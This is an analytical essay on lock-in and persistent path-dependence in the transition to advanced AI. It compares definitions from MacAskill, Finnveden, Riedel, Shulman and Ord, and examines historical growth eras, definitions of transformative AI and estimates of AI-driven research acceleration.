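# Lock-in and the Long-Run Effects of the Transition to Advanced AI

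## What lock-in and path dependence mean

In the study of humanity's long-term future, lock-in is an event after which some feature of the world, such as who governs or which values the powerful hold, has far fewer likely long-run outcomes than before. Most writing on lock-in concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

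In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives an example of lock-in. A country, company or alliance emerges from the development of AGI with no military rival. It writes a constitution, builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and gives that AGI control of the police and the army. It also keeps copies of the original AGI to check later versions against, so the interpretation of the constitution stays the same for centuries. MacAskill thinks such an order could last indefinitely.

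The general claim behind the example is older than his essay. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions, plausibly trillions, of years. If this is right, a few decades of politics could determine which values institutions pursue for a period far longer than recorded history.

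Questions of this kind belong to macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale choices most affect how civilisation's long-term future goes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered the field, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It became a core subject at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose *Macrostrategy Research Group* studied existential risks and the long-term consequences of present actions. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates in *Macrostrategy research* that probably only dozens of people do dedicated, AI-relevant work in the field. Riedel wrote an earlier set of notes on lock-in before co-writing the 2022 paper, and Forethought, the research group that MacAskill co-founded, hosts that paper alongside his own essay. Because these works are connected, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers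 would be.

### The older meaning, from economics

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. The QWERTY keyboard is the textbook example. Typists learned the layout, manufacturers built machines for trained typists, and the layout remained in use after the typewriters it was designed for were gone.

*Unlocking “lock-in” and path dependency* (Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues, 2022) traces the debate to economists of the mid-1980s and early 1990s, chiefly Paul David and Brian Arthur, who pointed out that an inefficient technology can become the industry standard and remain so for a long time. Sociologists applied the idea to consumption habits, and political scientists applied it to institutions, where the timing and order of decisions can make them very hard to reverse. In the 2000s the idea reached climate policy as "carbon lock-in",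 the infrastructure, laws and habits that keep economies on fossil fuels. Lock-in in this older sense is usually bad, and people could usually switch but don't want to bear the cost.

David was uneasy about the word "lock-in" because a hasty reader might suppose that the early events themselves created the stability. An accident determined the keyboard layout, but the shared habits of typists and manufacturers kept it in place. Similarly, which constitution the AGI enforces might depend on who won a race by a few months. Whether that constitution stays in force depends on how well the enforcement works, and evidence about the race has no bearing on that.

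### Four definitions and one constitution

Writers on the long-term future have proposed several tests for lock-in, which do not all give the same result for the constitution or similar cases.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". He uses the idea to classify existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of civilisation's potential. Extinction locks in a world without humans, an unrecoverable collapse locks in a world without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia locks in a civilisation with little or no value. The EA Forum similarly defines value lock-in as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

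Whether a change is impossible depends on who would make it. The citizens under the constitution cannot repeal it, while the AGI that commands the army is physically able to but was built so that it never would. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman decline to use Ord's wording for this reason. A definition based on ability has to specify who has which options, which is hard to do for beings designed to dislike certain changes.

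The physicist Jess Riedel instead defined lock-in in terms of the structure of power, using Bostrom's term "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021), values are locked in when an AGI is the singleton and its values do not change over time. The lock-in is global if it covers all life that originated on Earth.

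The constitution passes this test easily, but some similar cases do not. Suppose two powers, neither able to conquer the other, bind themselves by a treaty that AGI systems on both sides enforce. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, and the treaty might last as long as the constitution would. The treaty might just qualify as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, since he allows that a moral code which agents enforce on one another could be one. Or suppose that many independent groups send settlers into space in different directions, and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. Finnveden and his co-authors count this as a lock-in event, even though it makes the absence of any singleton permanent. Riedel's formula therefore describes one way in which values could stay fixed, but it is too narrow to define lock-in in general.

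*AGI and Lock-in* gives a third definition, based on probability rather than ability or structure. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before then, and a much smaller set of possibilities has any non-trivial probability afterwards. The paper also defines a narrower version, global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of those that powerful actors might previously have ended up adopting, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever leave that subset. The lock-in need not be permanent. It can last millions of years, as long as it substantially affects the value of the future, and it would still count if it ended after a billion years when humanity met an alien civilisation.

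Whose uncertainty is this? Finnveden and his co-authors do not mean the guesses of people alive now, who know too little. They imagine an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course, and who still treats the weather or the exact DNA of future people as random. Say that such an observer, before the war that produces the hegemon, gives ten possible constitutions a 10% chance each of being in force a million years later. After the war one of them stands at 95%. Lock-in has happened, and it may have happened before anyone switched on the enforcing AGI, because the outcome of the war was what removed the uncertainty. (The figures are only an illustration.)

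This definition works for the treaty and the scattered settlers, and nobody has to decide what an AGI "could" do. It has two weaknesses. First, it sets no threshold, so if the observer's ten constitutions shrink to five at 20% each, it is unclear whether that counts as lock-in. Second, as the people who proposed it concede, it classifies a hegemon that writes down its first thoughts and freezes them the same way as a society that has reflected for centuries, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind. Most people would want to treat the two very differently.

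MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in that he knows, and then argues that the underlying idea is really a matter of degree. He prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence, which an effect shows if it meets three conditions:

- The effect could easily have failed to occur, had history gone another way.
- It will, in expectation, last for a meaningful fraction of the time that civilisation lasts, assuming that this is a long time.
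- It changes how good one should expect the future to be, even the very distant future.

The constitution meets the first condition if a different victor would have written a different text, and the second if the enforcement holds. Whether it meets the third depends on what the text says. A clause that fixed the colours of the flag for a billion years would meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because it wouldn't matter to anyone.

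MacAskill's objection to "cannot escape" definitions goes beyond the puzzle about who is able to do what. In a variant of the example, the hegemon's rulers keep full legal and practical power to tear up the constitution, but they live for a very long time, like the society they have made, and leave it as it is. By an inability test, this society is not locked in, because its rulers could change it at any time. But they will not, and everyone else lives with the result for as long as if change were impossible. MacAskill thinks such cases are among the central ones that the term "lock-in" ought to cover.

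He also rejects the obvious repair, which is to call any state locked in if it will probably persist. A loose reading of "persist" includes things that nobody would call lock-in, while a strict one excludes both a society stuck forever in cycles of boom and bust and events that fix a direction without fixing a regime. His example of such an event is whether the United States or China becomes the global hegemon after the creation of superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend. Government under either might change beyond recognition over the following ages, but which country won could still make a lasting difference to how good the future is.

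His version has a drawback in its third condition, that an effect must change the expected value of the future. People who disagree about what is valuable will disagree about which events qualify. Two possible constitutions might produce utterly different civilisations, but if nobody can say in advance which would be better, the choice between them does not meet the condition. This is sensible for deciding what to do, since an effect gives no guidance if we can't tell whether it is good or bad, but it is a little odd for describing history.

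### Five pictures of the future

How much any of this matters depends on what the long-run future looks like in general. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set out five possibilities.

| Picture | What happens to intelligent life | Is the outcome settled today? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Extinction | Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years | Yes |
| B. Evolution | Darwinian pressure spreads life through the stars and drives it towards maximal reproductive fitness | Yes |
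| C. Moral convergence | Reflection reliably leads intelligent beings to one "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures | Yes |
| D. Permanent unpredictability | At no point can anyone predict what intelligent beings will choose over the next thousand years | No, and it never will be |
| E. Contingent stability | Many features of society can hold for millions or trillions of years, in many different shapes | No, but early events could settle it |

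In arguing for E, they claim only that, given AGI, well-resourced actors who wanted a very stable institution could build one. They discuss only briefly whether anyone will want to. They think D unlikely, but they allow that one could reasonably argue that the future will end up as A, B or C describes, even though the stability in E is possible. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution with a goal that they could not later revise. Perhaps most people, after thinking for long enough, would arrive at fairly similar ideas of what is good. In either case, early choices would still make little difference, even though the technology for lock-in would exist.

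The border between D and E is also less firm than it looks in the table. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* divides long-run futures into those in which governments lock in whatever they choose, those in which military competition leads to a predictable result, and those that stay truly dynamic. The last might come about only because somebody deliberately prevented the other two. An open future would then result from an early decision, which Karnofsky says might be the most important development of all time.

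Lock-in doesn't have to be bad, either. Ord's categories can give that impression because he built them to classify catastrophes. Finnveden and his co-authors agree that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but they note that people might want to make some basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever being locked in. They see promise in an institution that resists all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Building one might require some of the techniques a tyrant would use. Karnofsky is warier and finds lock-in scary by default, though he makes a partial exception for things like protections of human rights.

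### From the singleton to the Forethought papers

Bostrom's 2005 note, which wrote up remarks he had published in 2002, already contains most of the elements of lock-in. It describes a singleton, which can prevent internal or external threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine, and it could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends. Bostrom thought that life from Earth would more likely than not form one eventually. He suggested, with little argument, that it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

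The gap remained for years. When Karnofsky argued that this might be the most important century in history, he named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his case and admitted that he had no in-depth technical report on it, only Riedel's informal notes. The 2022 paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (dated October 2023 in Forethought's web edition) was the first long attempt at such a report. MacAskill had given the subject a chapter in his book *What We Owe the Future*, also published in 2022.

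His 2025 essay, part of the series *Better Futures*, used the idea in a new way, to answer the objection that, extinction aside, the effects of present actions "wash out", fading over time until they make no predictable difference. In January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) extended the argument in *Beyond existential risk*. They argued against Maxipok, Bostrom's principle that reducing existential risk should be the overwhelming focus for anyone trying to improve humanity's long-term prospects, on the grounds that people can also influence those prospects through the way values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. Maxipok is one of Bostrom's best-known conclusions, and he had also done much to start the idea now used against it. In the same month Forethought published papers on how an international AGI project might work and on AGI and world government, so the discussion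 had moved some way from definitions towards institutional design.

### Scale, contingency and persistence

People often conflate three questions when they argue about lock-in, though each needs different evidence. The first is how much advanced AI would change the way people live, produce and govern themselves. The second is how contingent the result is, meaning whether different early events would have led to a different one. The third is how long the result would last.

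A change can be large, lasting or contingent without being all three. The QWERTY layout was contingent and has lasted, but it is a small thing. Picture B describes an enormous and lasting change that nobody's choices affect. Karnofsky thinks much of his own argument would survive even if lock-in were impossible and billions of years of unpredictable developments lay ahead, because this century would still be the last chance to shape the passage from a world run by humans to a world run by something very different. The change in that case would be large and partly contingent, but its effects would not persist.

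MacAskill's three conditions cover contingency, persistence and the effect on value, but not scale, so a modest change could in principle satisfy all of them. Large-scale change enters his argument as a possible cause of lock-in. He assumes that AGI would drive explosive technological development, which would produce many of the inventions that make persistence possible within years or decades. A reader who doubts that development would be explosive can therefore accept everything Finnveden and his co-authors say about feasibility and still think that lock-in is a problem for a later century.

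## What past transitions can and cannot tell us about AI

The usual argument that AI could change civilisation on a vast scale compares it to the spread of farming and the rise of industry. These are the two standard examples of a civilisational transition, a change in how humanity lives, produces and governs itself. Writers mostly measure such changes by how fast the world economy grows or how well people live, and the two measures lead to very different conclusions about farming.

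### Growth eras and their doubling times

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Hanson (1998) described world history as a few eras of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last. He used 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, from two million BC to the present to estimate how long the economy took to double in each era. The figures below come from his May 2000 revision.

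Hanson fitted the data with two models. The first adds four exponential curves together, as if the old and new economies grew side by side without affecting each other. The second, which he preferred, joins three curves with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula from economics. If x is output from the old way of producing and y is output from the new way, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A higher value makes the change from old to new sharper, and a value near zero makes it very slow. The best fit gave a value of a of 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and only 0.094 for industry, which complemented farming.

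| Era | Doubling time, CES fit | Doubling time, sum of four curves |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| An extra curve with no clear meaning | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 18 days to 4 years |

The last row is an extrapolation. In the CES fit, output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson also counted an earlier step, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the foraging population. Animal brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. If the next era speeds up by one of these three ratios, the world economy will double every week or two. Within six years of becoming noticeable, such growth would multiply the economy by more than all the growth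 since two million BC. Hanson thought such a change likely within a century, provided that faster growth is possible. In the December 2000 version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" it.

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the paper the main attempt he knows of to explore whether another such jump is possible. It is a weak basis for a forecast because it extrapolates from only three ratios, one of which compares brains with economies. The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of formula. Both formulas fit the estimates about equally well (average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%), but one puts the next doubling time at about two weeks and the other allows four years.

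When Hanson refitted both using only data up to 1900, the plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred CES version predicted 22-fold. It has not done well since, either. It put the world in the middle of a slow shift towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, but world output has grown by roughly 3% a year in this century, which means doubling in more than twenty years. A slowdown need not last, though. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* points to earlier ones that each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. (Coefficient Giving is a grant-maker whose name was Open Philanthropy until 2025.)

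The early data are worse because nobody recorded prehistoric output. Hanson used a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who inferred output from population because consumption per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. Hanson had only two population figures from before 10,000 BC, about ten thousand people in two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The estimated growth rate for the whole foraging era therefore depends heavily on these two figures, which alone imply a doubling every 221,000 years.

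Different starting figures would change the picture. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, the notes for an economic history course, starts with 10,000 foragers 75,000 years ago, when Hanson's curve already has nearly four million. If foragers grew from DeLong's number to the few million that Hanson has at the start of farming, they doubled every 8,000 years or so. Farming then sped growth up less than tenfold, not 250-fold. (DeLong's 10,000 may count only the ancestors of people alive today, in which case the two don't conflict.)

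Others see no separate eras. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2000) argued that population and output have grown faster than exponentially for most of known history, on a path that would reach infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. Hanson's own curve of this type reached infinity in 2004 and fitted much less well. One modeller of long-run growth, commenting on the EA Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, wrote that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate.

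Growth has sped up enormously before, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the possibility of another acceleration just because nobody alive has seen one. But we can't reliably predict from past accelerations when the next would happen or how fast growth would become.

### Wellbeing before and after industry

By measures of wellbeing, the Industrial Revolution stands far above any other transition in recorded history. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser tracked six measures from 1000 BC to AD 2000: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, the capacity to make war (a stand-in for technology) and the share of people living in a democracy. All six bend sharply soon after 1800. Average life expectancy moved by perhaps five years over the nearly three millennia before industry, then rose by about 36. World income per person stayed between about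 $90 and $200 (in 1990 dollars) until 1800 and reached $6,539 by 2000. The Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, by Muehlhauser's estimate, but he found no lasting bend in the curves after it.

He acknowledges several gaps in the comparison. He found no long-run data on happiness or social life. The energy and war figures cover only the leading regions of East and West. He assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution caused the bend, but says this is "quite plausibly wrong". His income series is also DeLong's, so it does not independently support Hanson's.

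Muehlhauser concedes that an event could have prevented a rise that would otherwise have come, in which case the charts would show only a flat line. He doubts that this has happened, because he thinks such a rise needed several conditions that were probably not all in place before industrialization. But the possibility matters especially for lock-in, because a future regime that held humanity at its present level for a million years would also produce a flat line. The size of the change on a chart is therefore a poor guide to how much of the future an event has determined.

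Muehlhauser mostly leaves out the transition to farming for lack of data, and its rank among past transitions depends heavily on the measure. On Hanson's measure, it was comparable to the Industrial Revolution. But DeLong writes that people who gave up foraging for farming got shorter, sicker and more unequal, because better technology led to more people rather than better lives. Karnofsky also guesses, on his blog Cold Takes, that quality of life fell noticeably. So an AI transition "as big as farming" might multiply output many times while most people's lives got worse.

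### What would make AI transformative

The comparison with farming and industry also serves as a definition. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI meets if at least one of three things is true:

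- AI could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI could do, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

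Only the test about jobs and wages is easy to apply in advance. An investigator could list the tasks that made up the jobs of 2016, then check which ones AI can do unaided and at what price. The test measures what AI can do rather than its effect on employment, so AI could pass it while laws or customers' habits kept people in work. The other two tests require hindsight, because it takes time to see what drove a transition.

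Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, which later published a note stressing that it meant a change of "extremely large magnitude", since people also use phrases like "fourth industrial revolution" for smaller changes. His definition does not include speed, so a transition that took two centuries would still count. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) nevertheless attributes to him the further condition that the change take much less time than the earlier revolutions did.

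In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) considered the phrase "comparable to the industrial revolution" still unclear and proposed three levels of transformative change. At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

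Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. A sign of such a change would be that nobody in the domain could go back without putting themselves at a serious disadvantage. For example, any army that gave up swarms of autonomous drones might lose to those that kept them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of the AI of their day could plausibly cause this kind of change.

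AI is "simply transformative" if it affects most important parts of life, as electricity did. The main sign would be a rise in productivity across the whole economy. This can come late, after many further inventions have made the technology useful, so flat productivity would not settle whether AI is transformative in this sense. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes how quickly new technology takes effect as a classic debate about past industrial revolutions. Another sign would be dependence. Removing electricity now would very likely cause a catastrophic loss of life, and the same would be true of AI if hospitals and trade could not run without it.

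Radically transformative AI would shift measures of wellbeing and progress as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or reverse a trend that people had thought irreversible. A break in life expectancy or income per person as large as those in Muehlhauser's charts would qualify. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that a single technology has caused such a change alone. Clusters of technologies seem to have produced the earlier revolutions, though AI may be more of a cluster than a single invention.

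All three levels refer to potential impact, which weakens them as tests. A system can belong to the top level before any statistic has changed, and years without change would not rule that out.

### From size to leverage

None of these definitions requires that anyone be able to steer the change. The adoption of electricity is practically irreversible, but both democracies and dictatorships have used it.

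The researcher Ben Garfinkel (2018) made this point in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists. He accepted that effects on the future matter most, that technology will change the world greatly, and that AI will very likely be among the most transformative technologies. But he denied that working on AI must therefore be a good way to influence the future. To do that, people have to find something that "could go one way or the other", with an outcome that is likely to last and that they can foresee to be good or bad. These conditions are close to the ones MacAskill set for persistent path-dependence seven years later.

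Garfinkel imagines an Englishman in 1780 who wants industry to go well for people alive today. It is not clear that he could have done much. He might not even have noticed that anything unusual was happening. The economist N. F. R. Crafts estimates, according to Econlib, that British income per person rose from about $400 in 1760 to only $430 in 1800 (in 1970 dollars), or less than 0.2% a year. Even if he had seen further than his neighbours and promoted coal, he could not have known that burning it would change the climate for thousands of years. An effect can be contingent and lasting, yet give people at the time no useful influence because they cannot foresee it.

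Farming gives a different reason for doubt. People took it up independently in several regions, including the Near East, China, Mesoamerica and the Andes. Our species has existed for perhaps 300,000 years, yet according to *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, lasting moves to settled life, farming, inequality, warfare, cities and states began between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago. If one band of foragers had refused to farm, others would have farmed instead. The broad course of the change probably did not depend on anyone's choice, although details such as which languages and gods spread with the farmers may have.

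Hanson's account of growth fits this picture. He suggests that a new era may begin once the economy reaches a certain scale, in which case it arrives at roughly the same time whatever individuals decide. On this reading, the growth eras used to argue that AI will be enormous also imply that people have little say over whether the transition comes. People might still have a say over who gains power from it, which the growth series doesn't measure.

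Industrialisation began independently only once, in Britain, and other countries then copied it or had it forced on them. Historians disagree about which conditions it needed. Muehlhauser notes that in the ancient Greco-Roman world Archimedes practised something like modern science, Heron invented a working steam engine and an unknown inventor made an analogue computer, but no industrial revolution followed. With no second independent case to compare, we cannot tell whether industrialisation took a rare coincidence, which one war or one bad ruler could have prevented, or whether the conditions build up slowly, so that some country would have met them all sooner or later.

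Garfinkel was doubtful about lock-in as well. Apart from the major religions, he saw few past choices whose effects had lasted even for hundreds of years, and he found it harder still to identify cases where people could have predicted what would be good. He thought irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely to come soon, even if progress was rapid. He still favoured work on AI safety and governance, because he knew of no cause that offered high assurance of long-term impact, and probably fewer than a hundred people were working on these problems with the very long term in mind. In a chapter of *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) later added that general purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy, have typically transformed societies very gradually and at different times in different places. When change is this gradual and uneven, there are few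 single moments at which anyone could settle the outcome.

The main reply, which draws on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is that AI could itself hold and enforce values, like the AGI that guards the constitution in MacAskill's example. Earlier technologies such as the plough and the steam engine depended on their owners, who could die, change their minds or lose wars. If AI does differ in this way, the shortage of lasting lock-ins in the past is weak evidence about the future, because the means of creating them did not exist.

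This reply depends on AI being unlike farming and industry in the respect that matters, so comparing AI with them cannot establish leverage. It also does not resolve Garfinkel's worry about foresight, because someone who could fix a value for a million years would still have to judge whether it would be a good one in a world very unlike today's.

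## Whether AI could bring change on that scale, and how fast

The case for an AI transition of that size has to start from AI's own abilities, because we cannot predict what AI will do from past growth eras. The most developed version of this case is about research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that the supply of human researchers has limited the pace of technological progress. They think that if AI could do the researchers' work, the supply of research labor would grow so fast that a century's worth of progress would probably take less than ten years. To illustrate, they compress the years since 1925 tenfold. On that timeline, people would walk on the moon in 1929, and the first test of an atomic bomb would come only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

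### The sum behind a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of human research effort at no more than 4% a year. For AI, they use four trends as they stood in early 2025. (Training produces a model, and inference means running the finished model.)

| Trend | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | 4.5x |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | 3x |
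| Work a model of fixed quality does per unit of computing power | about 10x |
| Computing power available for inference | 2.5x |

The first two rows multiply to more than 10x a year, so each year developers can train models as if they had over ten times the computing power of the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers use the whole gain to make models cheaper to run, which roughly gives the third row. Prices support this figure. Running a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better one cost about $0.04. If each chip does ten times as much work each year and there are 2.5 times as many chips, AI research effort grows 25-fold a year. That is a 2,400% increase, 600 times the growth rate of human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the true figure is higher, because developers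 can also use the gains to make models smarter.

While AI does only a tiny fraction of the world's research, even this growth barely affects the total. After what they call parity, when AI contributes as much research as all human researchers together, total research effort grows almost as fast as AI's contribution. They give two scenarios for the decade after parity.

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
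|---|---|---|
| Training compute | no growth | 2x a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x a year | 5x a year |
| Inference compute | 2x a year | 2.5x a year |
| AI research effort | 5x a year | 25x a year |
| AI research effort over ten years | about 10 million-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

The conservative total is 5 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 9.8 million. (One sentence in the paper gives ten billion, which does not fit its own table.)

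How much research does a century of progress take? MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent on S is below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent on A is negative because people make the easy discoveries first. When research effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which the model uses as the normal pace.

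For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), about 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, so research effort ends the decade about 620 times as large as it began. In the conservative scenario, it grows by a factor of ten million, which by the paper's calculation would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress at the normal pace.

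### Where the sum could fail

The conservative scenario includes no feedback from AI improving AI, so the argument can succeed without an intelligence explosion. It still requires AI to reach parity, algorithms to keep improving after training runs stop growing, and thinking to make up for a shortage of physical work.

The conservative scenario assumes that algorithms improve 10,000-fold with no growth in training compute, and this assumption is shakier than it looks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that past algorithmic gains have mostly favoured very large training runs. If this pattern were extreme, better algorithms would help only while computing power kept growing, and capabilities would stall when it stopped. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs only because runs kept getting larger,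 in which case they might find other kinds if growth stopped.

Physical experiments are the more familiar problem. A drug trial takes as long as the drug takes to work, and a million extra scientists can't share one particle accelerator. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by treating research as 70% thinking and 30% physical labour and equipment, roughly the split between labour and other costs in research budgets. If the physical part does not grow at all, the required increase in thinking rises from about 600-fold to about 7,000-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the increase in the conservative scenario.

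However, this formula allows extra thinking to compensate for a lack of laboratories without limit. In a footnote that credits the economist Phil Trammell, they try a less generous formula, in which each doubling of research effort adds the same fixed amount to the pace of progress. Ten million times the effort then makes technology grow by about 20% a year, only slightly more than the 15% needed for a tenfold acceleration, and the calculation ignores that discoveries become harder to make. They concede that on this version "the case no longer seems clear". The result therefore depends heavily on how well thought can replace experiment, which nobody has measured at close to this scale.

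MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not. AI systems could reanalyse old data, run simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiments. They also argue that average progress could reach a century's worth even if medicine made no progress, provided that mathematics and computing moved fast enough. Relying on an average makes their claim weaker than it sounds, because a hundred years of progress without penicillin or the contraceptive pill would have changed people's lives much less.

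The pace of change would also depend on energy and capital. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected training runs to grow roughly another 10,000-fold before power supply and other limits stopped that growth, probably within a decade. Robots could later relax these limits by building power plants, chip factories and more robots. In their toy example, automated factories take two years to copy themselves and devote three quarters of their capacity to doing so, which doubles the number of factories about every two and a half years. People would have to build the first robots, so this growth would start slowly.

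### Research automation in late 2026

AI developers already use AI in their research. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, some observers see this as the early stages of a self-improvement loop, while others see ordinary tools used in work that humans direct.

AI capabilities have grown faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. They relied on a trend in which the length of machine-learning tasks that leading models could generally complete doubled about every seven months. By June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time at roughly four months.

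The companies' own figures on research have also risen steeply:

- Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, according to figures that *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) cites. Choosing which problems to work on remained the bottleneck.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive.
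- In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Its 2025 models had managed 50%.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Most of these figures measure code, spending or opinion. They show that researchers find the tools worth using, but a company that merges eight times as much code may not make discoveries eight times as fast.

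Independent tests have produced less impressive results. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors had already made the training 33 times faster over 82 steps, and the models started from a late point in that series. The models added only small improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. In another test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting studies. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an essay on these early case studies titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

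*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot picks the fruit within its reach, and people still have to pick the rest. A better robot reaches higher, but its early harvest can make it look closer to replacing the pickers than it is.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff, computing power or any other outside input. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

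- The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- The number of points by which capability rises when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, this is about 6.5.
- The proportion by which one more index point raises research productivity. Nobody has measured this well.

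The product exceeds 1 only if the last number is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. To estimate that number, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised productivity by about 9%. The product is then about 0.6, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

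The margin is small given how rough the inputs are. Estimates of algorithmic progress go as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and research effort may now be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. They also think the gain per point has been increasing. Two of them wrote in a METR (2026) note on an earlier version of the paper that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

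An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose a training run splits its computing power equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, the run would still need half as much computing power as before, and no further gains could come from that source. Or AI might get rapidly better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without improving much at the messier work that most of the economy needs. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* likewise argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

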